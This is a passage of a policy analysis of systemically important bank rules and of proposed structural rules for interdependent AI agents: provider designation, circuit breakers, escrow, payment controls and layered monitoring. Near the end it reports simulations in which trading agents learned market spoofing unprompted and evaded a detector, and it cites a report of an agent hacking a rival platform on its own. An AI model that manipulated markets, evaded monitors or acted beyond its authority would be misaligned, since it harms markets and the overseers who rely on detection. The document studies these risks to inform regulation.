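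Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has filed a lawsuit accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the capital proposals. The Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final (Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The accusation is unproven, and even if true, it would not show that 1.2 is the wrong factor. But a court can more easily examine how regulators chose a number than decide what it should have been.

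The banks also disagree among themselves. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the new measure of short-term funding, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it, according to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026). Dividing by risk-weighted assets favours banks that have a lot of them, so the choice of denominator shifts capital requirements from some banks to their competitors.

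### How far the judgements move the number

For JPMorgan Chase's 2015 method 2 score, the formula gives a surcharge of 4.7%. The alternatives that came up in the dispute and in the original paper would change it by these amounts:

| Change in the calculation | Effect on the surcharge (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Slope at either end of its 99% confidence interval | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| All scores treated as 1.2 times too high | −0.4 |
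| Loss-absorbing debt counted as the banks propose | −1.0 |
| Reference score of 200 instead of 100 | −1.5 |
| A bank with $50 billion in assets as the reference | +2.2 |
| Harm rising with the square of the score | +4.7 |

More data would narrow only the first of these, because the others depend on what counts as harm and how much of it society should accept from a single bank. Someone who wants a lower surcharge can correct only the errors that made it too high, and someone who wants a higher one can correct only those that made it too low. The 2026 proposal corrects the drift in the scores and the excess weight on short-term funding, and both corrections lower requirements. The proposal does not revisit the assumption that harm is proportional to the score, which the Federal Reserve itself said had probably made the surcharges too low.

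The banks stay in the same order under all of these alternatives. JPMorgan Chase always needs more extra capital than State Street, and every reference bank that the Federal Reserve considered implies some surcharge for all eight. The case for requiring more capital from more systemically important banks is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular amount. Publishing the formula did not settle how large the surcharges should be, but it let critics on both sides see which assumption they disagreed with and how much it affected the result. The Basel Committee published its 15% limit on exposures between G-SIBs without a calculation, so critics had much less to examine.

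The dispute over growth was also partly avoidable. In 2015 the Federal Reserve knew that fixed dollar amounts would go out of date, but it relied on later reviews to correct them. It proposed a correction eleven years later, when billions of dollars of capital depended on the decision. Choosing an index at the start would still have required judgement, but regulators would have made the choice before anyone knew which banks would gain from it.

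## Whether the largest banks became safer

The largest banks hold far more capital than they did when regulators announced the surcharge. In 2012, the Tier 1 capital of G-SIBs was 6–9% of their risk-weighted assets, depending on the region. By 2019 it was around 14% or higher in every region, according to the FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020). Their leverage ratios, which don't weight assets by risk, rose from 2.5–4% to 5–6.5%.

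These figures do not show what the rules for G-SIBs achieved, because capital requirements rose for all banks in the same years. A better test is to compare G-SIBs with other large banks.

### What changed after designation

Violon, Durant and Toader (2020), in *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks*, made this comparison for 97 banks in 22 countries from 2005 to 2016, each with more than €200 billion in assets at the end of the period. Regulators published the first list of G-SIBs in November 2011, so the economists compared the years up to 2011 with later years. They counted a bank as a G-SIB if it had appeared on the list by 2016.

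The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at other banks from the change at G-SIBs. The averages for yearly growth in total assets show how it works:

| | 2005–2011 (%) | 2012–2016 (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-SIBs | 10.3 | 0.5 | −9.8 |
| Other large banks | 12.6 | 8.5 | −4.1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −5.7 |

Growth slowed at all large banks, but by 5.7 points more at G-SIBs. After allowing for economic conditions in each country, Violon and colleagues put the difference at 5.8 points. They estimated the effect of designation on other measures in the same way:

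| Measure | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital as a share of total assets | +0.6 | Yes |
| Tier 1 capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | −0.1 | No |
| Cash and central bank balances as a share of assets | +2.3 | Yes |
| Customer loans as a share of assets | −1.1 | No |
| Return on equity | −3.1 | Yes |
| Average interest rate paid on deposits | +0.1 | No |

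The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, yet designation had no visible effect on the ratio of capital to those assets. One reason is that other banks also raised their capital, some of them under surcharges set by their own countries. Another is that the average risk weight of G-SIBs' assets rose by 4.6 points relative to other banks. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 has risk-weighted assets of 40 and capital of 5, a ratio of 12.5%. If its capital rises to 5.6 and its risk-weighted assets rise to 44.8, the ratio is still 12.5%. Violon and colleagues could not rule out that some G-SIBs had moved into riskier business, but they thought a more likely cause was new rules that gave trading activities higher weights. The share of bad loans at G-SIBs had, if anything, fallen.

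Violon and colleagues concluded that designation did not harm lending, but they measured loans as a share of each bank's assets. If that share holds steady while the balance sheet grows more slowly, lending grows more slowly too. Their result shows that G-SIBs did not single out loans for cuts, but G-SIBs may still have lent less than they would have without the rules. The FSB found that total credit had kept pace with GDP, and that other lenders had made up for any reduction by G-SIBs.

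The finding on funding costs is also uncertain. Throughout the period, G-SIBs paid about 0.4 percentage points less for deposits than comparable banks, perhaps because depositors expected governments to rescue G-SIBs, or because large banks are more diversified. Violon and colleagues found no significant change in G-SIBs' relative deposit costs after designation and inferred that the expectation of rescue persisted. But their estimate has a standard error of 0.14 points, so it is compatible both with no change and with a rise of nearly 0.4 points, which would have removed most of the advantage.

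The slowdown in growth is the most robust result. It held when Violon and colleagues changed the dividing date, left out Chinese banks or matched each G-SIB with the most similar non-G-SIB. But the crisis had hit G-SIBs harder, and some might have stopped growing anyway while they repaired their balance sheets.

### Shrinking for the year-end

Violon and colleagues suggested that G-SIBs had limited their growth to keep their scores down. A bank can keep its score down more cheaply by shrinking for a few days around the date supervisors measure it, a practice known as window-dressing. Derivatives and repo suit this because banks can reduce them quickly.

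The gain from cutting derivatives at year-end is small for most banks but large for a few. Suppose a bank accounts for 5% of the worldwide total of over-the-counter derivatives, which adds about 33 points to its score. If it cuts its derivatives by a fifth at year-end, its score falls by about 6 points, which usually leaves its surcharge unchanged. But a bank that would otherwise score 233 drops below the threshold of 230, and its surcharge under the Basel scale falls from 1.5% to 1%. With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs $5 billion less capital.

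*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) presented causal evidence of window-dressing, using data that supervisors had collected from banks. The Basel Committee published the paper on the same day as its proposed remedy, *Global systemically important banks* (2024). The proposal called window-dressing "unacceptable" because it undermines the purpose of the surcharge and can disrupt markets when many banks withdraw at once.

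The Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values, and asked whether to average daily, month-end or quarter-end figures. If a bank normally holds 100 of some asset but cuts it to 60 for ten days around the end of every quarter, its quarter-end figures average 60, while its daily figures average about 96. The Committee saw benefits in making daily averages the default.

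Banks disputed the evidence of window-dressing and opposed the proposed remedy. The Financial Services Forum (2024) objected that the evidence showed window-dressing in only one of the current Basel method's 13 indicators (the American version has 12), and in only three of the six years from 2016 to 2021. It also opposed daily averages. The IIF (2024), a global association of financial firms, argued that banks can do little to influence their scores by window-dressing because the scores are relative. If every bank shrinks by a tenth at year-end, no bank's share of the total changes.

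The second argument leaves out each bank's incentive. Suppose a bank holds 400 of a worldwide total of 10,000, a share of 4%. If all the others shrink by a tenth and it does not, its share rises to 4.4%. So the bank has a reason to shrink because the others do, even if the scores end up where they started and the only lasting effect is a yearly disturbance in the repo and derivatives markets. The Forum's objection is stronger, since a practice confined to one indicator can move few banks across a threshold. But it is an argument that the problem is small, and using averages would still remove the problem.

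The Committee took comments on its proposal until 7 June 2024. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal includes a similar change.

Window-dressing can't explain much of the slower growth that Violon and colleagues found. It could also have affected their figures, because they used annual accounts, which most banks draw up on the date used for the score. But window-dressing lowers a bank's measured growth only in the year it starts, and the slowdown lasted for five years.

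### The Financial Stability Board's evaluation

The FSB published its draft evaluation in June 2020 and the final version in the spring of 2021, after receiving 28 written responses. The evaluation covered the rules for systemically important banks as a package, which included the surcharge, loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision and procedures for resolving failing banks without public money. It did not cover general capital requirements, mandatory clearing or margin rules.

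Much of the evaluation was about whether investors still expected governments to rescue the largest banks. Investors lend at lower interest rates to banks they expect to be rescued, so a fall in this funding advantage would suggest that the reforms were credible. The FSB estimated the advantage in several ways, including by comparing the prices of credit default swaps on 172 banks, of which 27 were G-SIBs and 53 were important only in their own countries.

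Another of its methods used share prices. The FSB's economists constructed a portfolio that gains when large financial firms do better than the very largest ones. The average return on this portfolio measures the extra reward investors want for holding firms that a government is less likely to rescue. The economists then estimated how sensitive different groups of shares were to it and calculated

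advantage = (β₁ − β₂) × average return on the portfolio

where β₁ is the sensitivity of other large banks and β₂ that of systemically important banks. For 2012 to 2019, β₂ was −0.53 and the average return about 2.6%. The estimate of β₁ was −0.32, but since it was not statistically significant the economists set it to zero, which gives an advantage of 1.4% a year. Had they used the estimate itself, the result would have been about 0.6%. The table compares the two approaches for all three periods.

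| Period | FSB's estimate (% a year) | Using the estimated β₁ (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 to June 2007 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2009 to 2011 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2012 to 2019 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both columns show that the advantage fell after 2011, when the reforms began, but only one shows it much smaller now than before the crisis. The FSB concluded that it was not much smaller, and also found no significant decline in the prices of credit default swaps from their pre-crisis level. It warned that the pre-crisis years are a poor benchmark because investors underestimated risk everywhere at the time. The pattern also varied by region. Under the share-price method, the advantage fell from 5.1% to 0.3% in the United States but rose from 1.1% to 2.0% in Japan.

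The FSB also compared how banks had behaved, using difference-in-differences as Violon and colleagues had. Both found that G-SIBs had become less profitable relative to other banks and had not cut loans as a share of assets. But the FSB found no material difference in liquid assets, while Violon and colleagues had found a significant increase.

The FSB weighed the benefit of fewer and milder crises against the cost of more expensive credit, and reported a net gain under conservative assumptions. In its final report, it concluded that the reforms had reduced systemic risk and moral hazard, the temptation to take risks whose losses fall on others, without material side effects.

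The evidence supports only a cautious conclusion about whether the reforms made the largest banks safer. The FSB had written in its draft that the fall in funding advantages should not be read as an effect of the reforms. It also reported that measures of systemic risk based on market prices had been broadly stable from 2000 to 2019 except during the crisis, so their fall after the crisis was a return to normal. Governments had also continued to support banks, using public money in at least eight cases since 2016, five of which involved banks important to their own countries. The FSB did not try to isolate the effect of the surcharge, and it had few bank failures from which to judge whether resolution works.

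### March 2020

The FSB checked its conclusions against the pandemic and found that banks had so far absorbed the shock, with the help of unprecedented support from governments and central banks.

An addendum, also titled *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (FSB, 2021), extended the economists' estimates to August 2020. The funding advantage of the largest banks had risen by between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points since March. From 2012 until the pandemic, it had averaged about one percentage point by the same method. Investors may have concluded that governments would not let any large bank fail. The economists also considered whether small businesses' troubles had hurt smaller banks more, but their method compares large banks with very large ones, and neither group typically lends much to small firms.

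Evidence from the market for loss-absorbing debt was mixed. Most banks outside the United States stopped issuing it in March and resumed after markets recovered, while issuance by American G-SIBs peaked that month. The extra interest investors demanded rose sharply but stayed far below 2008 levels.

March 2020 tested banks' ability to withstand fear of losses more than actual losses, because public support kept many borrowers from defaulting. It was also a weak test of bank runs. Investors withdrew money from certain funds, and firms rushed to raise cash for margin calls, but much of that money ended up as deposits at large banks.

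### March 2023

Three years later, depositors ran on two banks in the same month. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets and was not a G-SIB. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, it had not yet recognized about $15 billion of these losses in its accounts, which was close to its entire equity.

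On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have been about four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

American law normally requires the deposit insurer to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, so uninsured depositors usually lose money. On 12 March the authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk and protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve began lending to other banks against the face value of their bonds rather than their lower market value.

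An exposure limit would not have helped, because Silicon Valley Bank's losses came mainly from government-backed bonds, which the American limits largely exempt. Its weakness was its depositors, who knew one another and withdrew their money together. A capital surcharge of 1% would have added a little over $1 billion of capital, compared with $15 billion of unrecognized losses.

The authorities' decision also exposed a limitation of the G-SIB score. The fear in March 2023 was that depositors elsewhere would notice their own banks held similar bonds. The score does not measure this kind of common exposure. Because the authorities intervened, nobody knows whether the failure would have spread otherwise.

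Credit Suisse was a G-SIB with a surcharge of 1%. After years of scandals and losses, including those on Archegos, its customer deposits fell by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. Its common equity at the end of that year was still 14.1% of risk-weighted assets. The run resumed in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. On 15 March the Swiss central bank and the financial regulator said that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later the government announced that UBS, its main Swiss rival, would take it over.

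The state backed the deal with a guarantee for up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and another for up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. UBS gave up both guarantees that August, and taxpayers lost nothing on them. The regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, but holders of the bank's senior loss-absorbing debt lost nothing. This was the clearest test yet of the resolution reforms, and the authorities chose a state-backed rescue over the resolution plan they had spent years preparing.

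Capital is a weak defence against a run. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash, 80 in loans and capital of 8, and can sell loans at short notice for only 80% of their value. It can pay out the first 20 from cash. After that, it loses 1 of capital for every 4 it raises, so its capital runs out after it has paid out another 32, or 52 in total. A surcharge that raised its capital to 9 would let it pay out 56, but it would still fail if depositors wanted 75.

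Extra capital may still prevent a run from starting by giving depositors less reason to fear for their money. But depositors left Credit Suisse despite its high capital ratio because they doubted that the bank had a future. The American surcharge takes short-term funding into account, but it requires more capital rather than more cash.

### Why one rule's effect is hard to isolate

Violon and colleagues estimated the combined effect of everything that followed from designation. A bank on the list faced a surcharge, requirements for loss-absorbing debt, more demanding supervision and more attention from investors, and comparing it with banks off the list cannot separate the effects of each. The comparison group was also changing. The number of banks that countries had designated as domestically important rose from 11 in 2013 to 132 in 2018, according to the FSB. If G-SIBs raise their capital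 by 2 points because of a surcharge and other large banks raise theirs by 1.5 points because of a similar domestic rule, a difference-in-differences estimate shows an effect of only 0.5 points.

The opposite error occurs when customers move between lenders. Suppose the rules slow G-SIBs' growth by 3 points, and the banks in the comparison group grow 1 point faster because they gain some of the G-SIBs' customers. The estimated slowdown is then 4 points instead of 3. Such moves may account for part of the 5.8-point slowdown that Violon and colleagues found. Data on banks do not show business that moves to funds and other non-bank lenders. The FSB warned that risks may have shifted to these lenders, so safer banks alone do not prove that the financial system is safer.

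Central banks also affected many of these measures. They bought bonds on a huge scale after the crisis, which left banks with more cash, and Violon and colleagues thought this partly explained the increase they found at G-SIBs. Emergency lending in March 2020 and March 2023 cut both episodes short, so they don't show how banks would have coped alone.

The hardest problem may be that large banks rarely fail. In the Federal Reserve's calibration, if a bank's failure would do twice as much harm as the reference bank's, the surcharge cuts its chance of failing from about 0.6% to 0.3% a year. At those rates, 30 G-SIBs would average 1.8 failures in ten years without the surcharge and 0.9 with it. If failures were independent, the chance of seeing exactly one would be about 30% in the first case and 37% in the second, so one failure in a decade would be almost no evidence of whether the surcharge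 worked. Even if the failure rate without the surcharge were known precisely, confirming that it had halved would take roughly a century, and longer in practice because failures cluster in crises.

### Evidence that could separate the effects

Researchers can learn more from what banks do than from how often they fail. Banks just above and just below a surcharge threshold are otherwise similar, so differences in how they later lend and raise capital would mostly reflect the half-point difference in their surcharges. Window-dressing makes this comparison less reliable because it lets some banks choose which side of the threshold they are on. Basing scores on daily averages would reduce this problem, but few banks are near a threshold in any year.

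Researchers would also need to know how much capital each bank must hold and how much more it holds. The FSB found no consistent disclosure of either. A bank that holds far more than required may not respond to a higher surcharge, and treating it like one that only just meets its requirement hides the effect on banks that do respond.

To test the effect of the 15% exposure limit, supervisors could compare pairs of G-SIBs whose exposures were between 15% and 25% of capital before the rule took effect with pairs just under 15%. They could then see whether the larger exposures shrank and where the money went. The Mexican simulations suggest that where the money goes matters as much as whether the exposures shrink, because lending that moves to many new borrowers can spread losses further.

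The Federal Reserve's proposed cut in American surcharges could also be a useful test, since it would change requirements for eight banks while those of foreign G-SIBs stayed the same. But the Federal Reserve plans to revise its general capital rules at about the same time, which would mix the effects again. Introducing the two changes a year or two apart would make their effects easier to separate.

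Supervisors could use existing data on runs to compare daily withdrawals in March 2023 at banks with similar depositors and similar bond losses but different amounts of capital. If the better-capitalized banks lost deposits more slowly, capital does more to prevent runs than the arithmetic of forced sales implies. If they did not, protection against runs has to come from cash, deposit insurance and central bank lending.

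## Structural rules proposed or in force for interdependent AI systems

Banks depend on technology companies as well as on each other. If hundreds of banks rent computing power from one cloud provider, an outage can stop them all at once. The EU and Britain have passed laws to address this shared exposure, and both laws could eventually cover companies that supply AI models. Neither law governs how AI agents deal with one another. Proposals for rules that would do so come mostly from researchers, who have tested very little of what they propose.

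### The EU's oversight of technology providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risk that their technology fails. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a technology provider as critical and oversee it directly.

Designation starts with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The authorities then assess how important a provider is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions and how easily its customers could replace it, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. The provider has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers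 under DORA?*

These criteria resemble the G-SIB score, which also counts substitutability. But designation is a yes-or-no decision, and it brings supervision instead of a capital requirement. Unlike the score, the registers record who depends on whom, which is close to the network map Haldane asked for in 2009.

In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 providers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialist financial technology. As of early December 2026, the list includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future but gave no date.

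For now, DORA affects AI developers mainly through their customers. In July 2026 the authorities told financial firms how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement puts no new duties on developers. But DORA already requires financial firms' technology contracts to include terms on matters such as incident reports, audits and subcontractors.

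*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Microsoft, traces a weakness in contracts of this kind to the AI supply chain. A developer trains a model, other companies adapt it, and a bank uses it. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know those limitations. Some risks appear only when the parts interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but give the other companies duties that reflect what they know and control.

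DORA has also begun to produce data that a loss model would need. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, of which about 29% began at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures count reports, and a single event can generate many of them, as the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal did. Treating each report as a separate failure would overestimate how often things fail and underestimate how many firms fail together.

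Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubt how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though DORA's list of critical providers includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that DORA covers critical providers only in their cloud business, and aims only to keep their services running. Their first criticism understates the law's reach, since the list also includes network and data companies. The second is more serious, because an AI model could work exactly as designed and still lead every bank to sell the same asset on the same day, without any outage for the authorities to prevent.

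### Britain's critical third parties

Britain created a similar regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury designates a company as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, then jointly oversee the company.

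The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They apply to subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, but only to the services they provide to the financial sector. The companies must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. Regulators can also demand information and make further rules.

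Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating both AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, 2026). The Treasury began by designating four large cloud companies. The law doesn't limit how many companies it can designate, so it could add an AI developer later.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the financial sector's reliance on cloud providers since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few of them could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). The regime is based on this conclusion rather than on an estimate of losses. Like the stylized models of contagion, the conclusion gives only the direction of an effect, not its size.

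EU and British oversight of Google and Microsoft had an early test in the autumn of 2026. A Google Cloud outage affected several European firms for hours in October, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours in November. The two outages do not show that oversight failed, because it is meant to improve recovery as well as prevention. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank concluded financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. Yet neither regime limits how many firms may depend on the same provider.

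### What officials have said about AI agents

In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee warned that more autonomous AI could amplify price swings and cash shortages. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considered agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions. One rule is unlikely to deal with both, because similar information is a common exposure and interaction across institutions is a possible channel of contagion. The committee also wanted clarity about who is liable when an autonomous system makes a mistake or enables fraud, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*.

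In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mainly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These firms may not be typical of the sector.

The FCA plans to work with AI developers on a framework that covers an agent's identity, the authority its user has given it, and who is responsible for its actions. It also said its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to serious AI failures and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful evidence because they should be more common than disasters.

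The FSB published a report on AI and financial stability in November 2024. Cecchetti and colleagues cite it among the main contributions to the subject.

### Adjusting the rules for banks

Cecchetti and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU body that monitors systemic risk, propose changing existing financial rules before creating new ones. They matched features of AI, such as its speed and the small number of providers, with five known sources of systemic risk, then asked which rules might need adjusting.

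Their most urgent proposal is to recalibrate capital and liquidity requirements. Banks might need more capital against operational losses if AI makes cyber-attacks more frequent, and more liquid assets if AI lets depositors withdraw their money faster. Central banks might have to lend within minutes or less, perhaps using AI. Exchanges might need to halt trading in more markets and more often.

Cecchetti and colleagues describe these changes only qualitatively, without saying how much more capital or cash a bank should hold, and have not tested them. They expect recalibration to be enough to keep the financial system resilient, but concede that dependence on a few AI providers and uniform models may require more fundamental reform. Those risks are the most specific to AI, so the concession weakens the case for relying on familiar tools.

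### Slowing or separating agent markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose rules for the agents themselves. They consider the possibility that many limited agents could together do everything a person can, although no single agent could. They suggest that such agents should trade services in controlled markets. Every agent would need a verified owner to enter.

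These markets would have circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. Software would monitor for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in the new tools that agents create. At first, the market might raise fees or limit how often the busiest agents could use a service. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity and resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

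Starting with small interventions makes sense because a full stop also does harm. Agents may leave payments half made, and people who rely on the agents have to do without them. But the proposal does not set the level at which each response would begin, and these levels would be hard to choose for a market that does not yet exist. Speed adds to the difficulty, because if activity doubles every second, a breaker that takes ten seconds to react lets it grow about a thousandfold.

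A tiny tax on each interaction would slow agents more steadily. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea from proposals to tax financial transactions. At a tenth of a cent per message, an assistant that exchanges 200 messages to book a holiday would pay 20 cents, while an agent that queries a service a million times would pay $1,000. The tax doesn't require anyone to forecast a crash, but it would also fall on agents that send extra messages to check each other's work.

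Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of safeguards because they do not expect any one to be enough, and they hope the layers will fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses one harmful action in ten. If their failures are independent, one in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four rely on the same AI model and share its blind spots, one in ten may get past. Haldane and May raised the same problem about banks that are all alike.

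*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues), proposes keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy. They call the degree to which each can affect the other "permeability". As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. Agents might trade in their own currency, and regulators would control its exchange for ordinary money.

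A separate currency could limit financial losses, because a crash in its value would hurt only those who held it. But if a company's agents stopped working, the company would lose their services whatever currency they used. Complete separation would prevent that loss too, but it would make the agents useless. The paper also points out that no single actor controls permeability, which results from many people's choices, so companies would have to coordinate to keep their agents inside the barrier.

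Neither paper tests its proposals. The later one calls for prototypes, starting with narrow and easily controlled uses.

### Making someone pay for failures

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that AI providers should have "skin in the game", a financial stake in how well their systems perform. They compare this to the collateral that mortgage borrowers provide. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a similar rule for agents, requiring them to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

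*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard. It would apply to any user and agent that signed an agreement under it. For ordinary work, such as writing a report, a third party would hold the user's fee in escrow until an evaluator confirmed that the work met the agreed criteria. If it did not, the user would get the fee back.

Escrow is not enough when an agent has to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the customer can buy cover from an underwriter, who may also require collateral from the agent's provider. In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's fee is $2, the underwriter charges a $0.20 premium, and the provider posts $1 in collateral. If either side rejects these terms, the job goes ahead only if a human customer explicitly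 accepts the whole risk.

The standard does not specify how underwriters should estimate losses. Suppose the policy covers the full $10 and the underwriter keeps the collateral after a failure. Each total loss then costs the underwriter $9, so the premium covers expected claims only if at most about 2.2% of jobs end in total loss. Underwriters therefore need something close to a calibrated model, though only for one kind of job at a time.

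Correlated failure is a bigger difficulty. An underwriter that insures 1,000 of these jobs collects $200 in premiums. If each job has a 1% chance of total loss, claims after collateral average $90. When failures are independent, the chance that claims exceed the premiums is well under one in a thousand. If all the agents use the same model and can only fail together, claims still average $90, but the underwriter has a 1% chance of owing $9,000. AIG's sales of credit protection carried the same danger. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that insurance against AI failures could likewise become large and concentrated outside the traditional financial system.

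Hua and colleagues compare their scheme with margin and clearing houses, and list the clearing house as bearing the remaining risk in financial markets. In practice, its surviving members bear much of that risk, as the Nasdaq default showed. The standard has no equivalent group of members, so the underwriter bears any loss beyond the collateral, up to the policy's limit, and the customer bears the rest.

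Hua and colleagues tested the standard only in a simulation of customers, providers and underwriters, where they studied how the rules balanced customer protection against providers' willingness to take part. Because they supplied the risks themselves, the simulation can compare contract terms but cannot show how often real agents fail.

A related proposal, *RAILS* (2026), would add a layer that turns the checked outcome of a job into an instruction to release the fee, refund it, seize collateral or pay a claim. The paper calls this clearing, but the layer would settle individual jobs rather than net positions across many traders.

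### Watching agents and cutting them off

Payment systems could also serve as a point of control. Banks, card networks and exchanges already block payments under sanctions and money-laundering rules, as Denton points out in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a personal view published on the Bank of England's staff blog in September 2025. The same institutions could block an agent's payments.

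Denton lists several possible rules. Owners would register any wallet that an agent controls. Payment firms would manage agents' access more closely, restrict what agents could buy or how much they could spend, and escalate unusual transactions for review. In high-risk situations, the authorities could cut off agents' access altogether. These powers would be easy to withdraw if the fears behind them proved exaggerated.

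A spending cap resembles an exposure limit and would have the same problem with connected counterparties. If the cap is $500 a day for each wallet, someone with 1,000 wallets can spend $500,000 a day. The cap therefore depends on registration that links each wallet to its owner. Agents could also use cryptocurrency to avoid the cap, although Denton expects that most would still need exchanges to convert it into ordinary money.

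Denton goes too far in claiming that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without access to finance. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself, and blocking payments might not have stopped it. Blocking payments is best suited to agents whose harm comes from buying and selling, but nobody has yet tested it even for those agents.

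Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight for AI in finance. Software running alongside each model would block or isolate it within milliseconds if it broke preset limits. Each firm would combine the signals from all its models and could trigger circuit breakers or restrict access. Regulators would run agents that look for dangerous patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the whole system.

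The regulators' layer could help reveal a combined position like the one Archegos built. It would need data from many firms in a common format, and regulators would have to know which patterns were dangerous. Kurshan and colleagues also want the monitoring software to be diverse, so that one attack or error cannot disable every layer.

The paper illustrates the framework with spoofing, in which a trader places orders it does not intend to carry out in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, trading agents had learned to spoof without being told to. One group of researchers trained a detector against such an agent until the agent could escape detection only by trading honestly. Another group greatly reduced spoofing by changing the agent's training. These results support the first layer. According to the abstract, the case study shows the layered controls working in real time, but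 nobody has run the four layers together.

### Financial parallels

| Measure | Closest financial rule | Who or what sets the thresholds or amounts | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK designation of providers | The score that identifies G-SIBs | Authorities' judgement | In force |
| New capital and liquidity requirements | Existing requirements for banks | Left open | None |
| Circuit breakers for agents | Trading halts on exchanges | Left open | None |
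| Partly separate agent markets | Separation of commercial and investment banking | Left open | None |
| Escrow, collateral and underwriting | Margin | Underwriters' estimates of losses | Simulation |
| Controls on agents' payments | Sanctions and money-laundering checks | Left open | None |
| Four layers of oversight | Rules on banks' use of models | Firms and regulators | Earlier simulations of parts of the first layer |

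Most of the proposals openly borrow from finance. The parallel between separate agent markets and separate kinds of banking is looser, because *Virtual Agent Economies* draws the idea of separate markets partly from community currencies. *The Agentic Regulator* is meant to work alongside existing rules on banks' models, but its design is based mainly on the study of complex systems.

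## Testing the three financial rules on AI agents

A bank's exposure to another bank is an amount of money, and so is the capital that would absorb the loss. Exposure limits, clearing and capital surcharges all rely on this in some way. AI agents can depend on one another just as heavily, but that dependence is rarely expressed as an amount, and it is often unclear what would absorb the damage.

### What a cap on one model would measure

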